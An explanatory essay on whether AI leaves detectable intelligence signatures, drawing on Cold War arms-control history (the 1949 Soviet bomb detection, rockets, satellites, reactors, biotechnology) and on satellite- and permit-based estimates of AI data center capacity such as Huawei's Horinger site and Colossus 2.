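# AI and intelligence signatures: why it is hard to tell benign from malicious use, and what monitoring agencies can watch instead

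## What an intelligence signature is, and why AI is said to lack one

An intelligence signature is a measurable trace that distinguishes an object or activity from others. Agencies value signatures because governments hide their weapons programs, and a trace that only one kind of activity leaves is hard to explain away. Nuclear explosions leave such a trace, but many analysts argue that artificial intelligence (AI) does not, because hospitals and air forces use the same chips and models, and an outsider who can see them still does not know what they are for.

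### The filter papers of 1949

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb at Semipalatinsk, in northeastern Kazakhstan. Five days later a WB-29, the weather-reconnaissance version of the B-29 bomber, flew from Misawa air base in Japan to Eielson air base in Alaska, carrying paper filters to catch radioactive dust. After it landed, a Geiger counter detected traces of the dust on the filters.

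William Burr (2009), who edited the declassified papers on the episode for the National Security Archive, describes what followed. The Air Force sent up more flights, and Britain did the same when the US government warned that the contaminated air would pass north of Scotland. The US Navy had been collecting rainwater in Alaska and Washington for this purpose and contributed its own analysis. Tracerlab, a contractor, examined the debris, and the Los Alamos laboratory confirmed its findings on a separate sample. The Air Force concluded that the bomb had a plutonium core and had exploded between 27 and 30 August. On 23 September, President Truman (1949), in *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test*, told the public that the government had evidence of a recent atomic explosion in the USSR.

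The flight was part of a system in which three B-29 squadrons carried filter-paper scoops on weather routes over Japan, Alaska and the North Pole, according to Physics Today (1996). A military research board had approved routine monitoring in October 1948, ten months before there was anything to detect. The scientists also knew what to look for because they had sampled the air after American tests, and a signature is of little use without a reference to compare it with.

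*MASINT* (2022), a primer from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which heads the US spy agencies, defines a signature as a unique set of characteristics that differentiates one item or event from another. It gives the example of two bicycles. Someone who had never seen a bicycle would think a street bike and a beach cruiser were the same thing, but they differ in noise, weight, speed and heat, and these differences hint at what each is for. MASINT, short for measurement and signature intelligence, is the branch of intelligence that works from physical measurements like these. ODNI's *What is Intelligence?* lists it as one of six collection disciplines, along with others such as intercepted signals and human sources.

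An indicator is weaker than a signature. It is any observation that makes a hypothesis about a rival more or less likely without proving it. The Geiger reading was at first only an indicator. It set off the American detection network's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111. Anyone reasoning from the base rate (the share of cases that are what the monitor is looking for, before any test) would have expected another false alarm. On 9 September the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, could report to Truman only "an abnormal radio-active contamination" in the North Pacific. Chemical analysis established the cause.

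CIA operatives had also learned a good deal about production in the Soviet zone of Germany of distilled metallic calcium, which is used to make uranium metal. The agency's estimating office did not consider this evidence, and on 20 September, three days before Truman spoke, it still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb.

The 1949 flights did not need anyone's permission. Diplomats later called this kind of monitoring "national technical means", meaning a state's own satellites, sensors and interception, used without the other side's cooperation. The term entered treaty law with the US-Soviet missile agreements of 1972. In the text reproduced by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), each party agrees to use the "national technical means of verification at its disposal" to check compliance. According to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, this meant doing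 without on-site inspections, and the two sides also promised not to interfere with each other's equipment.

### Existence, capability and use

An outsider can ask whether a rival's project exists, how capable it is, and what its owner means to use it for. Evidence that answers one of these questions may leave the others open. In 1949 the debris showed within a month that the Soviet project existed. It showed less about capability, since isotopes could reveal the type of bomb but not how many more there were or whether bombers could deliver them. That October the Air Force estimated that the Soviets could already strike the northwestern United States with atomic weapons. Burr notes that they had only a handful of deliverable bombs by the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. The question of use hardly came up, because the only plausible purpose of an atomic explosion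 in 1949 was military.

A signature can also distinguish objects that look the same. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a radiation detector that told the missiles apart by the neutrons from their differently configured warheads. They argue that arms control has worked where trained experts could check a physical measurement against an objective standard, and that AI has no comparable method. The method they find missing, however, is one for detecting harmful outcomes before they happen, which is much harder than detecting that a rival has an AI project. Much of the argument over AI signatures confuses the two.

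### Training, inference, compute and open weights

Training means building a model from data. Developers train large general-purpose models, called foundation models, in two phases. In pre-training, software adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until the model is good at a broad task such as predicting the next word in a vast body of text. In fine-tuning, developers continue training on a much smaller, hand-picked set of data to fit the model to a specific task. In *The GPT Dilemma*, a study he wrote at OpenAI, Alan Hickey (2024) gives a military example. A model might learn to recognize objects in general during pre-training, and fine-tuning could then teach it to spot an adversary's missile movements. Pre-training takes far more data and computation than fine-tuning, so outsiders have a better chance of noticing it, but it reveals less about the model's purpose.

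Inference means running a trained model, for example to answer a question or classify an image. Each use takes far less computation than training did. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that training is therefore the best point to control access, since a trained model spreads easily and needs little hardware to run. However, Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that reasoning models, which use extra computation to work through a problem before they answer, can gain new capabilities without a new training run. A monitor who watched only for training would miss those gains.

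Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI models. Analysts measure it in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. Because clusters contain different chips, analysts often convert the total into H100-equivalents, each equal to the compute of one Nvidia H100. Compute is useful to outside observers because it is physical. Chips fill buildings, draw power and give off heat. By contrast, a finished model's parameters fit into fairly small files, which Hickey notes a thief could move without being easily noticed.

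The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, or weights, so anyone can download the model and run it unseen. Users can also retrain it to remove its safety restrictions. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can look at what customers do with it, but models with restricted access can leak. Meta tried to limit access to its LLaMA model, which then leaked onto the message board 4chan, according to Lamberth and Scharre.

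### Distinguishability and integration

AI is a dual-use technology, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. The label is not very informative, because nearly everything else that armies buy is dual-use too. International relations scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe replaced the yes-or-no label with two variables that run from low to high.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by four attributes:

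- Physical properties: a warship has heavy guns and armor that a cargo vessel lacks, whereas some of the germs that biological weapons use are microscopic and have peaceful uses too.
- Development path: some technologies need separate factories and methods for their military versions, and others come off the same line.
- Deployment pattern: where and how a state bases a technology can give its purpose away, even if the hardware is similar.
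- Speed of conversion: the longer it takes to turn a civilian asset into a weapon, the more time a rival has to notice.

AI does poorly on most of these, and worst on speed of conversion. Lamberth and Scharre observe that where the difference between a permitted and a banned system lies in software, a state can update the software after inspectors leave, which is much faster than building another missile. The development path is also a poor guide. Private developers do not design their products with military uses in mind, according to The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023), so the development of a product later used on a battlefield may show no sign of that use.

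Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. The more integrated a technology is, the more an inspection would expose. Nuclear technology is important but sits in a few isolated facilities, so an inspector at a reactor learns almost nothing about the host's tanks or its car industry. Drones are used widely in both military and civilian life, so an inspector who checks a civilian drone factory for hidden weapons work also sees trade secrets, the country's capacity for wartime production and possibly the weak points of military drones that the agreement doesn't cover.

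When distinguishability is low, a state must look closely to catch a violation, but when integration is also high, letting it look is too risky for the other side. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" and expect arms control to fail there, based on the history of two dozen weapon technologies.

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. They argue that military AI systems will probably look like their peaceful counterparts, so any signs of end use will lie inside the code, and a rival would need access to the system's inner workings to find them. States will refuse that access, because AI is spreading into so many weapons and products that even a limited disclosure could reveal something about the rest. More goodwill, or more certainty about what AI can do, would not remove this difficulty. Vaynman and Volpe instead suggest agreements about behavior rather than capabilities,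 which require only that a rival's actions be visible. The drawback is that a state can respond only after the damage is done.

Vaynman and Volpe's verdict on AI is a forecast, because AI was not among the technologies whose history they coded. They extended their theory to it in their closing pages. There is also a problem with the idea that marks of end use lie inside the code, and it makes inspection even harder. A foundation model's behavior comes from billions of parameters, and Fujimoto and Benz judge that the methods for interpreting them are still too immature to produce conclusive evidence. Even if those methods matured, an inspector might learn everything a general-purpose model can do and still not know who will use it, because much of the evidence about its use lies outside the model.

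### Four stages of ambiguity

Hickey borrows the concept of distinguishability from Vaynman and Volpe and asks how it changes over the life of a single technology, the foundation model. He divides that life into inputs, capabilities, use cases and deployment, and finds room for confusion at every stage. He rates most of the components of these stages on a range from very low to high. The ratings are his own judgments, not based on measurements, but they are specific enough to dispute.

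The inputs to AI are data, algorithms and compute. Hickey thinks compute is the most promising for telling uses apart, but he rates it only low to medium, compared with low for data and very low for algorithms. A cluster that a government sets aside for climate modeling could also run simulations for military planning. A monitor would have to find the compute, establish that it serves foundation models, work out whether it is doing training or inference, and then decide whether the purpose is civilian or military. Power consumption, water use and heat might help with the first three steps. The hardware is little help in determining purpose, because advanced chips are also used in phones, gaming and finance. Hickey sees one possible clue in the fact that battlefield equipment needs durable and reliable chips more than fast ones. He concedes that this doesn't help with intelligence analysis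 and military research, which can use off-the-shelf chips.

It is also hard to infer a model's purpose from its capabilities, and this gets harder as the technology improves. A model that helps doctors with diagnoses could help medics with battlefield triage. Long-term planning is useful to both a logistics company and a general staff, so testing a model for that ability doesn't reveal intent. States also tend to test civilian applications openly and military ones in secret, which leaves rivals unsure of both what the models can do and what they are for.

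Use cases are the tasks a model performs within a larger system that includes data feeds, interfaces and sometimes machinery. A company that fine-tunes a model to optimize commercial shipping has done most of the work of adapting it to military supply. Hickey writes that whether a system is civilian or military depends on who uses it. Hardware is the exception, and the only component he rates high. He cites Aegis, an American missile-defense system that can stop short- and medium-range missiles but would do badly at much else. He argues that because its limits were plain, the United States could deploy it in 2009 as a defense against Iran without seeming to threaten Russia.

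The models that armed forces deploy in drones mostly differ from civilian ones, because a drone has to compute on board, quickly, and within tight limits of size and weight, while a chatbot can rely on a distant data center. For scientific research or military planning, the military and civilian models may be the same. Hickey expresses the overlap as a ratio, y/x, where an x percent improvement in civilian capability brings a y percent improvement in military capability. If the ratio is close to 1, an outsider has almost no way to tell the two apart. In 2024 he thought the ratio was low because models were too unreliable for most military work. That is no longer a safe assumption. Two years later, Fujimoto and Benz described partnerships between defense contractors and leading AI companies, and they expect frontier models to augment existing military tools.

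### A strong claim and a weaker one

The statement that AI lacks a signature can mean two different things. The strong claim is that AI has no signatures at all. The best argument for it comes from Lamberth and Scharre, who write that an AI system's "cognitive attributes" are not easily observable from outside: a smart weapon can look just like a dumb one, and an autonomous vehicle's sensors may be visible when its algorithm is not. The Modern War Institute essay makes a similar point about superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in every field, and predicts that no equivalent of the 1949 filters will detect its arrival. If the strong claim is right, agencies would have to rely on spies and guesswork to determine whether an AI system exists, what it can do and how it is being used.

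Lamberth and Scharre do not go that far. A weapon that contains AI still has a size, a range and a payload, and they propose that states regulate those features instead of the software. A government worried about swarms of small autonomous drones could seek a ban on all small armed drones, autonomous or not. Cold War negotiators did something similar when they limited whole classes of missiles, which satellites could count, regardless of which ones carried nuclear warheads.

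The weaker claim is that AI has signatures of scale but not of purpose. Daley describes a large training run as a reasonably visible industrial event that needs chips, power and coordination and can generate evidence before the model is finished. He adds that the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that measurements such as power draw may allow workload classification (inferring what kind of job the chips are doing), and so separate the development of a model from its deployment. Even if that works, it would not show who the job is for.

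The weaker claim looks more plausible because it follows from how developers build the models. Pre-training uses the most compute and is general by design. Purpose comes later, through fine-tuning and prompts that use comparatively little compute. But scale can serve as a signature only for large projects, and an open-weight model running on a handful of machines may leave no trace that a satellite could find. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a big cluster is also an uncertain guide to capability, since better algorithms can achieve more with less compute.

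The strong claim is false if outsiders have found an AI project and judged its size from physical traces. The weaker claim is false if they have also learned its purpose without help from an informant, a document or the company that ran the model. Eight cases, from Cold War rockets to spies who used commercial chatbots, test both claims.

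## Rockets, satellites and reactors: when agencies could tell civilian from military use

During the Cold War, intelligence agencies had the problem that analysts now describe for AI, because rockets, satellites and reactors used much the same hardware for civilian and military purposes. Soviet missiles became easy to distinguish from space launchers over time, while civilian and military satellites became harder to tell apart. Most of the evidence comes from Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023), which tests their idea of a dead zone for arms control with case files on 24 weapon technologies.

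### Missiles and space launchers

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a modified R-7 intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Soviet missiles and space rockets flew from the same site, Baikonur. The Americans likewise launched both from Cape Canaveral, and used modified Atlas missiles to put their early Mercury capsules into orbit. In The Black Vault's *National Intelligence Estimate* (1973), American analysts explained that reusing missile boosters had let the Soviets make headlines cheaply and with a high chance of success.

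The shared hardware hid a rocket's purpose but helped outsiders judge its capability. In an estimate from about 1960, recorded in the diplomatic record as the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, analysts combined data from missile tests and space launches to work out the design of the Soviet ICBM. Because the missile and the space launcher used the same booster, every space launch gave evidence about the missile.

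Agencies found it harder to tell whether a program was civilian or military. The National Security Archive dates the first National Intelligence Estimate (a joint assessment by the US intelligence agencies) devoted to the Soviet space program to 5 December 1962. Its analysts reported that they had identified the program's major facilities, and that the program shared its boosters and launch sites with the missile force. They quoted a prominent Soviet scientist as saying that his country made no distinction between military and civilian space projects.

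The similarity between space boosters and missiles became a diplomatic problem in January 1964, when President Johnson proposed to a disarmament conference in Geneva that both sides freeze their long- and medium-range missiles, bombers and missile defenses. A state still free to build space boosters could stockpile them and convert them into missiles. The American plan therefore required each side to declare its missile and booster factories, explain what each space booster was for, announce every launch and let observers inspect the rocket beforehand. The Soviets refused the inspections, and the talks failed.

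Vaynman and Volpe blame the failure to agree on a freeze largely on the similarity of civilian and military rockets, but the records they draw on contain other reasons. The Soviet Union was behind in missiles and expected to catch up, so a freeze would have kept it behind. The United States had proposed the freeze, but its officials worried that inspectors might learn about US warheads and the devices that helped them get past defenses, and they privately decided that such inspections were not in the American interest. Inspections were necessary because the rockets were so alike, but it's not clear that either government would have agreed to a freeze even without that problem.

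Over the following years, missiles and space launchers became less alike. A missile has to survive an attack and take off at short notice in any weather, so both countries moved theirs from open pads into hardened silos, often in remote areas, and the Soviets later put some on mobile launchers. Missiles also came to rely mostly on solid fuel, which stays inside the rocket. A space launcher has to lift heavy loads but can wait for a clear day. Space launchers became larger, mostly kept using liquid fuel, which crews pump in at the pad, and flew from well-known sites after days of preparation.

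By the time of the CIA's *The Soviet Space Program* (1971), American analysts could easily tell Soviet space rockets from missiles. They attributed the change to the Soviets' more complicated space missions, which needed their own boosters and launch sites. In the SALT negotiations of the 1970s, the United States stopped asking for inspections, and both sides relied on their own satellites to count missiles. A state could in principle still have passed off missiles as space rockets, but only by leaving them on open pads, where they were easy to destroy.

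Other scholars credit better satellites for the success of SALT. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the rockets themselves had changed, and that the 1971 analysts attributed their new confidence to that change. The two explanations are hard to separate because a silo can serve as a signature only if an agency can photograph it. The case file on rockets also notes that improving satellites made the differences easier to see.

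The difference between space rockets and missiles may not last. Iran launched a satellite from a mobile launcher in 2020 and tested a solid-fuel satellite rocket in 2022, and China has also used mobile launchers for space missions. So far, observers have been able to tell these launches from missile tests. But if a country builds space rockets and missiles in the same factories, outsiders have less time to notice a switch from one to the other.

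### Satellites and the anti-satellite talks

In the 1960s most satellites had one purpose, which could often be identified from the orbit. Early spy satellites needed an orbit that passed over the poles, so that the turning Earth brought new territory into view on each pass. The United States launched these from California for safety reasons, while many of NASA's more visible missions left from Florida. In 1969 an American intelligence analyst, Edward Hinman, showed that open information about a Soviet spacecraft's orbit and radio signals was usually enough to identify its type, although Moscow announced satellites of different kinds under the single name Cosmos.

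The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which banned nuclear weapons in orbit, contained no provisions for checking compliance. American officials knew they might miss a bomb or two, but they thought that a small number would not upset the strategic balance, that they would notice a large deployment, and that the Soviets had little reason to cheat because missiles delivered warheads more cheaply. They also wanted to keep their spy satellites secret, and if they asked to inspect Soviet launches, the Soviets could ask to inspect the launches of those satellites.

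Civilian and military use became harder to tell apart once spacecraft could maneuver and dock. The 1969 edition of *The Soviet Space Program* listed the docking of unmanned craft, and then of manned ones, among recent Soviet space "firsts". A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also damage it. Some Soviet analysts feared that the US Space Shuttle might attack their satellites or drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow. In 1982, the CIA predicted that a new Soviet space station would provide cover for military research, including work on anti-satellite weapons.

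Armed forces were also making more use of satellites for navigation and targeting, and shipping companies and surveyors came to depend on them. By the 1980s, an inspector who examined a satellite for hidden weapons could have learned a great deal about its other functions.

The superpowers failed three times to limit anti-satellite weapons. In the talks of 1978 and 1979, the Carter administration wanted a ban that it could verify. The Soviets repeatedly asked to include the Shuttle among the banned weapons. The Americans refused, but they struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check that the Shuttle was harmless, and they suspected that some Soviet satellites had hidden abilities. In June 1979, while these talks were making little progress, the two governments signed SALT II, which limited missiles. The two negotiations are the closest thing in the files to a controlled comparison, because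 the governments and the year were the same but the technology was different.

*Dual Use Deception* dates a second failure to 1981–82, although the case files describe this episode only as Soviet proposals, including draft treaties at the United Nations, that Washington rejected. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that nobody could verify a complete ban because some systems built for other missions could attack satellites. It also said that any inspections that might help could expose American military secrets and harm civilian uses of space. When talks resumed between 1987 and 1989, American officials stressed the need for on-site inspection but were unwilling to accept its risks, even though they agreed to intrusive inspections of missiles under the INF Treaty in the same period.

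A government's claim that it can't verify a ban on a weapon is less credible when it also wants the weapon. The United States began successfully testing anti-satellite weapons in 1985, a year after the report to Congress, and the Soviets had been testing theirs since the mid-1970s. Some scholars blame the failure of the talks on the end of détente and worries about the nuclear balance. The signing of SALT II counts against that explanation for the first round, but the later rounds are harder to judge.

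### Three inspections or seven

The two sides had argued over an ambiguous signature before, in early 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. An explosion in the air leaves the kind of debris that American filters caught in 1949, but seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Because earthquakes are far more common than tests, even a good method of telling them apart would have left some ambiguous cases every year, and only a visit to the site could settle them.

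Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government would accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a seismologist. Inspections also gave foreigners a chance to spy, and the sides disagreed about procedures and treaty language too. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

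Opponents of a full ban also argued that a state could muffle the tremor from a test by setting off the bomb in a large enough underground cavity, a method called cavity decoupling. The method was real, but its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about the rock, the construction work and the other traces a cheat would leave. Opponents took the assumptions most favorable to a cheat and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the treaty. Supporters stressed how difficult the method would be and what would happen to a state that was caught. Daley, who draws on the historian Nancy Gallagher for this account, argues that the science limited the range of reasonable answers but did not determine which one was right.

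An international Group of Scientific Experts later spent two decades developing and testing ways to monitor nuclear explosions. Negotiators used its work in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, so better measurement eventually helped, but it took much longer than the diplomats of 1963 had.

### Why reactors came under inspection

Nuclear technology is as ambiguous as satellite technology, yet states have let foreign inspectors into their nuclear plants for decades. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. Reactors produce plutonium, which can serve as fuel or as the core of a weapon. A state can keep to a peaceful program until it turns the material into a weapon, and by then it has done the hardest part. In 1963 American analysts wrote that the early stages of the plutonium route were "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program".

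A senior US official argued in 1967 that intelligence agencies could often find a nuclear facility by their own means, but that without inspection it was usually impossible to know what went on inside. The agencies therefore usually could not tell what the facility was for.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspected plants that governments had declared as peaceful. In 1965 Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, explained what inspecting a centrifuge plant for enriching uranium would involve. Inspectors would need continuous access to the perimeter of the process buildings. They would measure the electricity and uranium going in, and compare them with the enriched and leftover uranium coming out. A plant that secretly made bomb material would struggle to make these figures agree, and inspectors could check them without studying the centrifuges.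 Some proposals to check AI data centers by metering their power use rest on a similar idea.

Under the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted IAEA inspections of their civilian nuclear plants. Vaynman and Volpe argue that these states could accept inspections because nuclear technology had few uses and was separate from everything else, so inspectors would see little else.

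The best evidence for this comes from West Germany. In 1967 its officials worried that the Soviets would use inspectors to steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but they did not mention any risk to the country's other forces. They also thought Moscow would have less reason to attack if it could check that Bonn was not building a bomb. President Johnson tried to calm the fear of industrial espionage by offering to open America's peaceful nuclear facilities to the IAEA.

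Other scholars attribute the treaty to the superpowers, which wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and pressed weaker states to join. That pressure may well be why many of them signed. It doesn't explain as easily why they were willing to accept the inspections, or why Iran in 2015 opened its nuclear program to one of the most intrusive inspection systems ever devised but refused to discuss limits on anything else.

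Inspections had gaps. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that was supposed to be civilian. In response, the main exporters of nuclear technology agreed to sell it only to buyers who accepted inspections. In the early 1990s the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons program showed that inspectors who visited only declared plants could miss a hidden one. In 1997 the IAEA adopted an Additional Protocol, which gave inspectors more intrusive tools, and pressed states to accept it.

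### Biology, and the contrast with chemistry

A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, an example Daley takes from Vaynman and Volpe. In 1925, when biotechnology was in its infancy, the Geneva Protocol banned the use of biological weapons in war, which others could observe, but not their production. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went further and banned their development and possession, but its negotiators left out any means of verification because they knew the Soviets would not accept on-site inspections.

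The Americans did not insist. Lacking enough evidence about use, they assumed that the Soviets would have few reasons to cheat, because they themselves had found little military value in biological weapons and had already decided to end their own program. But the Soviet Union invested heavily in these weapons and broke the treaty in ways that other states found hard to detect.

Inspection then became even harder to arrange. Scientists developed a practical method of genetic engineering in 1973, and by 2000 regulators had approved more than 125 genetically engineered drugs. Companies had valuable secrets to protect, and the necessary equipment was in laboratories all over the world. An attempt to add a verification protocol to the convention failed in the early 2000s. Daley also blames ordinary politics, including disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls.

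Chemistry had similar problems, since many chemical plants can make both industrial products and poison gas and the industry is enormous, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 provides for intrusive inspections. Vaynman and Volpe explain that governments already regulated chemical companies heavily, and that by the 1990s the technology was so mature and widespread that the companies had few secrets left to lose. Governments persuaded them to accept inspections, while biotechnology companies, whose research was moving fast, fought against being inspected.

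### The data set and its limits

To avoid choosing only convenient examples, Vaynman and Volpe tried to include every technology that states had used as a weapon or to carry weapons since the industrial revolution. They checked their list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. Five of the 24 technologies changed enough over time to need two entries, which makes 29 episodes. They graded each episode's distinguishability and integration as high or low, then looked at which agreements states had signed or tried to sign and what problems negotiators had raised.

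The grades sort the episodes into four outcomes:

| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Few obstacles (2 episodes): rockets after 1970, space technology before 1970. States reached agreements, some without inspections. | Cheating is hard to detect (6 episodes): rockets before 1970, nuclear and chemical technology, biotechnology before 1953, early firearms, hypersonic vehicles. States reached narrow agreements or accepted intrusive inspections in three cases, and reached no agreement in the other three. |
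| Many uses | Inspections reveal too much (16 episodes): ships, aircraft, artillery, submarines and others. States mostly relied on their own intelligence or restricted what inspectors could see. | Dead zone (5 episodes): cyber weapons, drones after 2006, motor vehicles, space technology after 1970, biotechnology after 1953. The only agreement is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification. |

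The researchers scored 23 episodes as strongly supporting the theory, one as moderately supporting it, five as neutral and none as counting against it. Such a one-sided result calls for some caution, because the grades are judgments from historical documents on a scale with only two steps, and the researchers knew how each negotiation had ended. They published their criteria, so other scholars can dispute the grades.

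The classification of biology and chemistry leaves room for judgment. Vaynman and Volpe grade modern biotechnology and chemical technology identically, as having few military uses and many civilian ones that are hard to tell apart. Yet they put chemistry in the same box as nuclear technology and biology in the dead zone, after looking at whether military or commercial concerns had mattered more in each negotiation. The placement therefore depends partly on the politics it is supposed to predict. Motor vehicles are another weak case. They count as strong support for the dead zone, but the table in *Dual Use Deception* records only that no agreements exist, whereas for drones, cyber weapons and satellites it records that states at least considered one.

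The data set also excludes technologies that are neither weapons nor vehicles for weapons, including components, logistics, means of production and technologies that improve other weapons. AI mostly belongs in the last group, and Vaynman and Volpe describe it as an enabling technology. They quickly graded twelve of the excluded technologies and rated ten of them, including semiconductors and high-performance computers, as widely used, with civilian and military uses that are hard to tell apart. Including these would have made the evidence for the dead zone look stronger, but they left them out because states had little to gain from limiting things like electricity or railroads. The lack of treaties on such technologies is therefore weak evidence about whether monitoring would have worked. AI resembles electricity in how widely people can use it, but unlike electricity it has already prompted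 serious proposals for international limits.

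## AI data centers seen from outside: what satellites and power records show

A large AI data center is the part of AI most like a missile silo, because it is big, fixed in place and slow to build. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Private researchers combine these photographs with permits and company filings to estimate a site's computing capacity. Their results support the claim that AI has signatures of scale, at least for large sites that nobody is trying to hide.

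### From cooling fans to chip counts

Epoch AI, a research group, keeps an open database of AI data centers, and its *Methodology* is a detailed public account of how to study them from outside. Its analysts usually hear of a site from a company announcement, a news story or a social media post, and then look for it in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched the county in Google Earth and found a large patch of freshly cleared land. They recognized the buildings on it because they already knew an Amazon site in Indiana.

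Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or a factory. Cooling units, which look like boxes with fans on top, sit around the building or on its roof. Backup generators, mostly diesel, stand in a row beside it. A substation connects the site to the grid. In the United States a substation is usually an open slab covered in equipment, but in China a rectangular building often encloses it, so an analyst who knew only American sites could miss it.

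The cooling equipment also indicates the site's size. Epoch AI fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model uses a unit's type, its floor area and the number and width of its fans to predict how much heat it can remove. The analysts multiply this figure by the number of units and divide by an allowance for other heat sources, such as lighting. This gives the IT power, the most that the computers themselves can draw. The whole facility typically draws about 1.3 times as much, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

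The analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, on one building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. The model estimated the towers' cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit lists it as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

To estimate compute from power, the analysts need to know or assume which chips a building holds. They use the type and number of chips if the company has disclosed them. Otherwise they infer the type from estimates of which company owned which chips at the time, and assume that chips start work about three months after their sale. The rest of a modern server and its network together use roughly three-quarters as much power as the chips, so a building with 100 MW of IT power would hold about 57,000 chips rated at one kilowatt each.

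Epoch AI expects four out of five of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site listed at 100 MW probably has between 71 and 140 MW. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, its model's prediction was 77 to 118 percent of that figure. But Epoch had tuned the model partly on those figures, so the comparison probably overstates the model's accuracy.

Misidentifying the type of cooling equipment causes much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

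Analysts can check satellite images against documents. American data centers normally need an air-quality permit because their diesel generators pollute, and the application may list the generators, the planned buildings and the owner. Epoch AI had six sources on the total power of OpenAI and Oracle's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

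Satellite images can also correct documents. In April 2026, campaign groups sued over gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that power data centers owned by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. The groups believed the site had 33 turbines. The state regulator later confirmed 46, and Cleanview, a market-data firm, counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. xAI may have added some of the turbines between the counts.

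Analysts sometimes use video and thermal images from drones to judge whether a site is running. A rival state can refuse drones access to its airspace, and measuring heat from orbit is harder. Landsat 8, a public satellite, takes thermal images at a resolution of 100 meters, and clouds often block its view (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*). HotSat-2, a newer commercial satellite, takes thermal images by day and night at 3.5 meters, fine enough to pick out a single large building.

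On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the sites in the database are in the United States, where many local governments publish permits online. Epoch AI's searches start from public information, so they are a poor test of whether analysts could find a site that nobody had mentioned publicly. Intelligence agencies have better satellites and other sources, but their success rate is secret.

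### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, was harder to assess than an American site because the analysts had fewer documents. Huawei had announced the data center, as Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* notes, but outsiders had to work out how large it was and which parts were running.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) traces the site's history building by building. Land clearing began in October 2023. In June 2025 a satellite image showed colored smears on some of the first building's cooling fans. The satellite records different colors at slightly different moments, so the fans must have been turning. In March 2026 water vapor hung over that building's towers but not over those of a second building, which still had a crane above it. By May the second building's fans were turning and cars stood outside, and by August a third building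 was running. For a fourth, the analysts relied on a local government notice about a completed inspection filing and allowed three more months for Huawei to install the servers.

Another part of the site has no cooling of the density that AI needs, so the analysts did not count it as AI capacity.

They estimated that the three running buildings had 170 MW of IT power and compute equal to about 81,000 H100s. According to Xataka, they put the cooling capacity of all four buildings at 286 MW and compared it with the substation's 304 MW and the backup generators' 230 MW.

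Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, published on 6 November 2026, reports that Horinger has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the world's largest AI data center. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts that site at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and 946 MW of IT power. In September 2025 the analysts counted 121 chillers there, enough for about 200 MW, an estimate they could check against SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing. The filing gave about 210 MW for the first group of chips.

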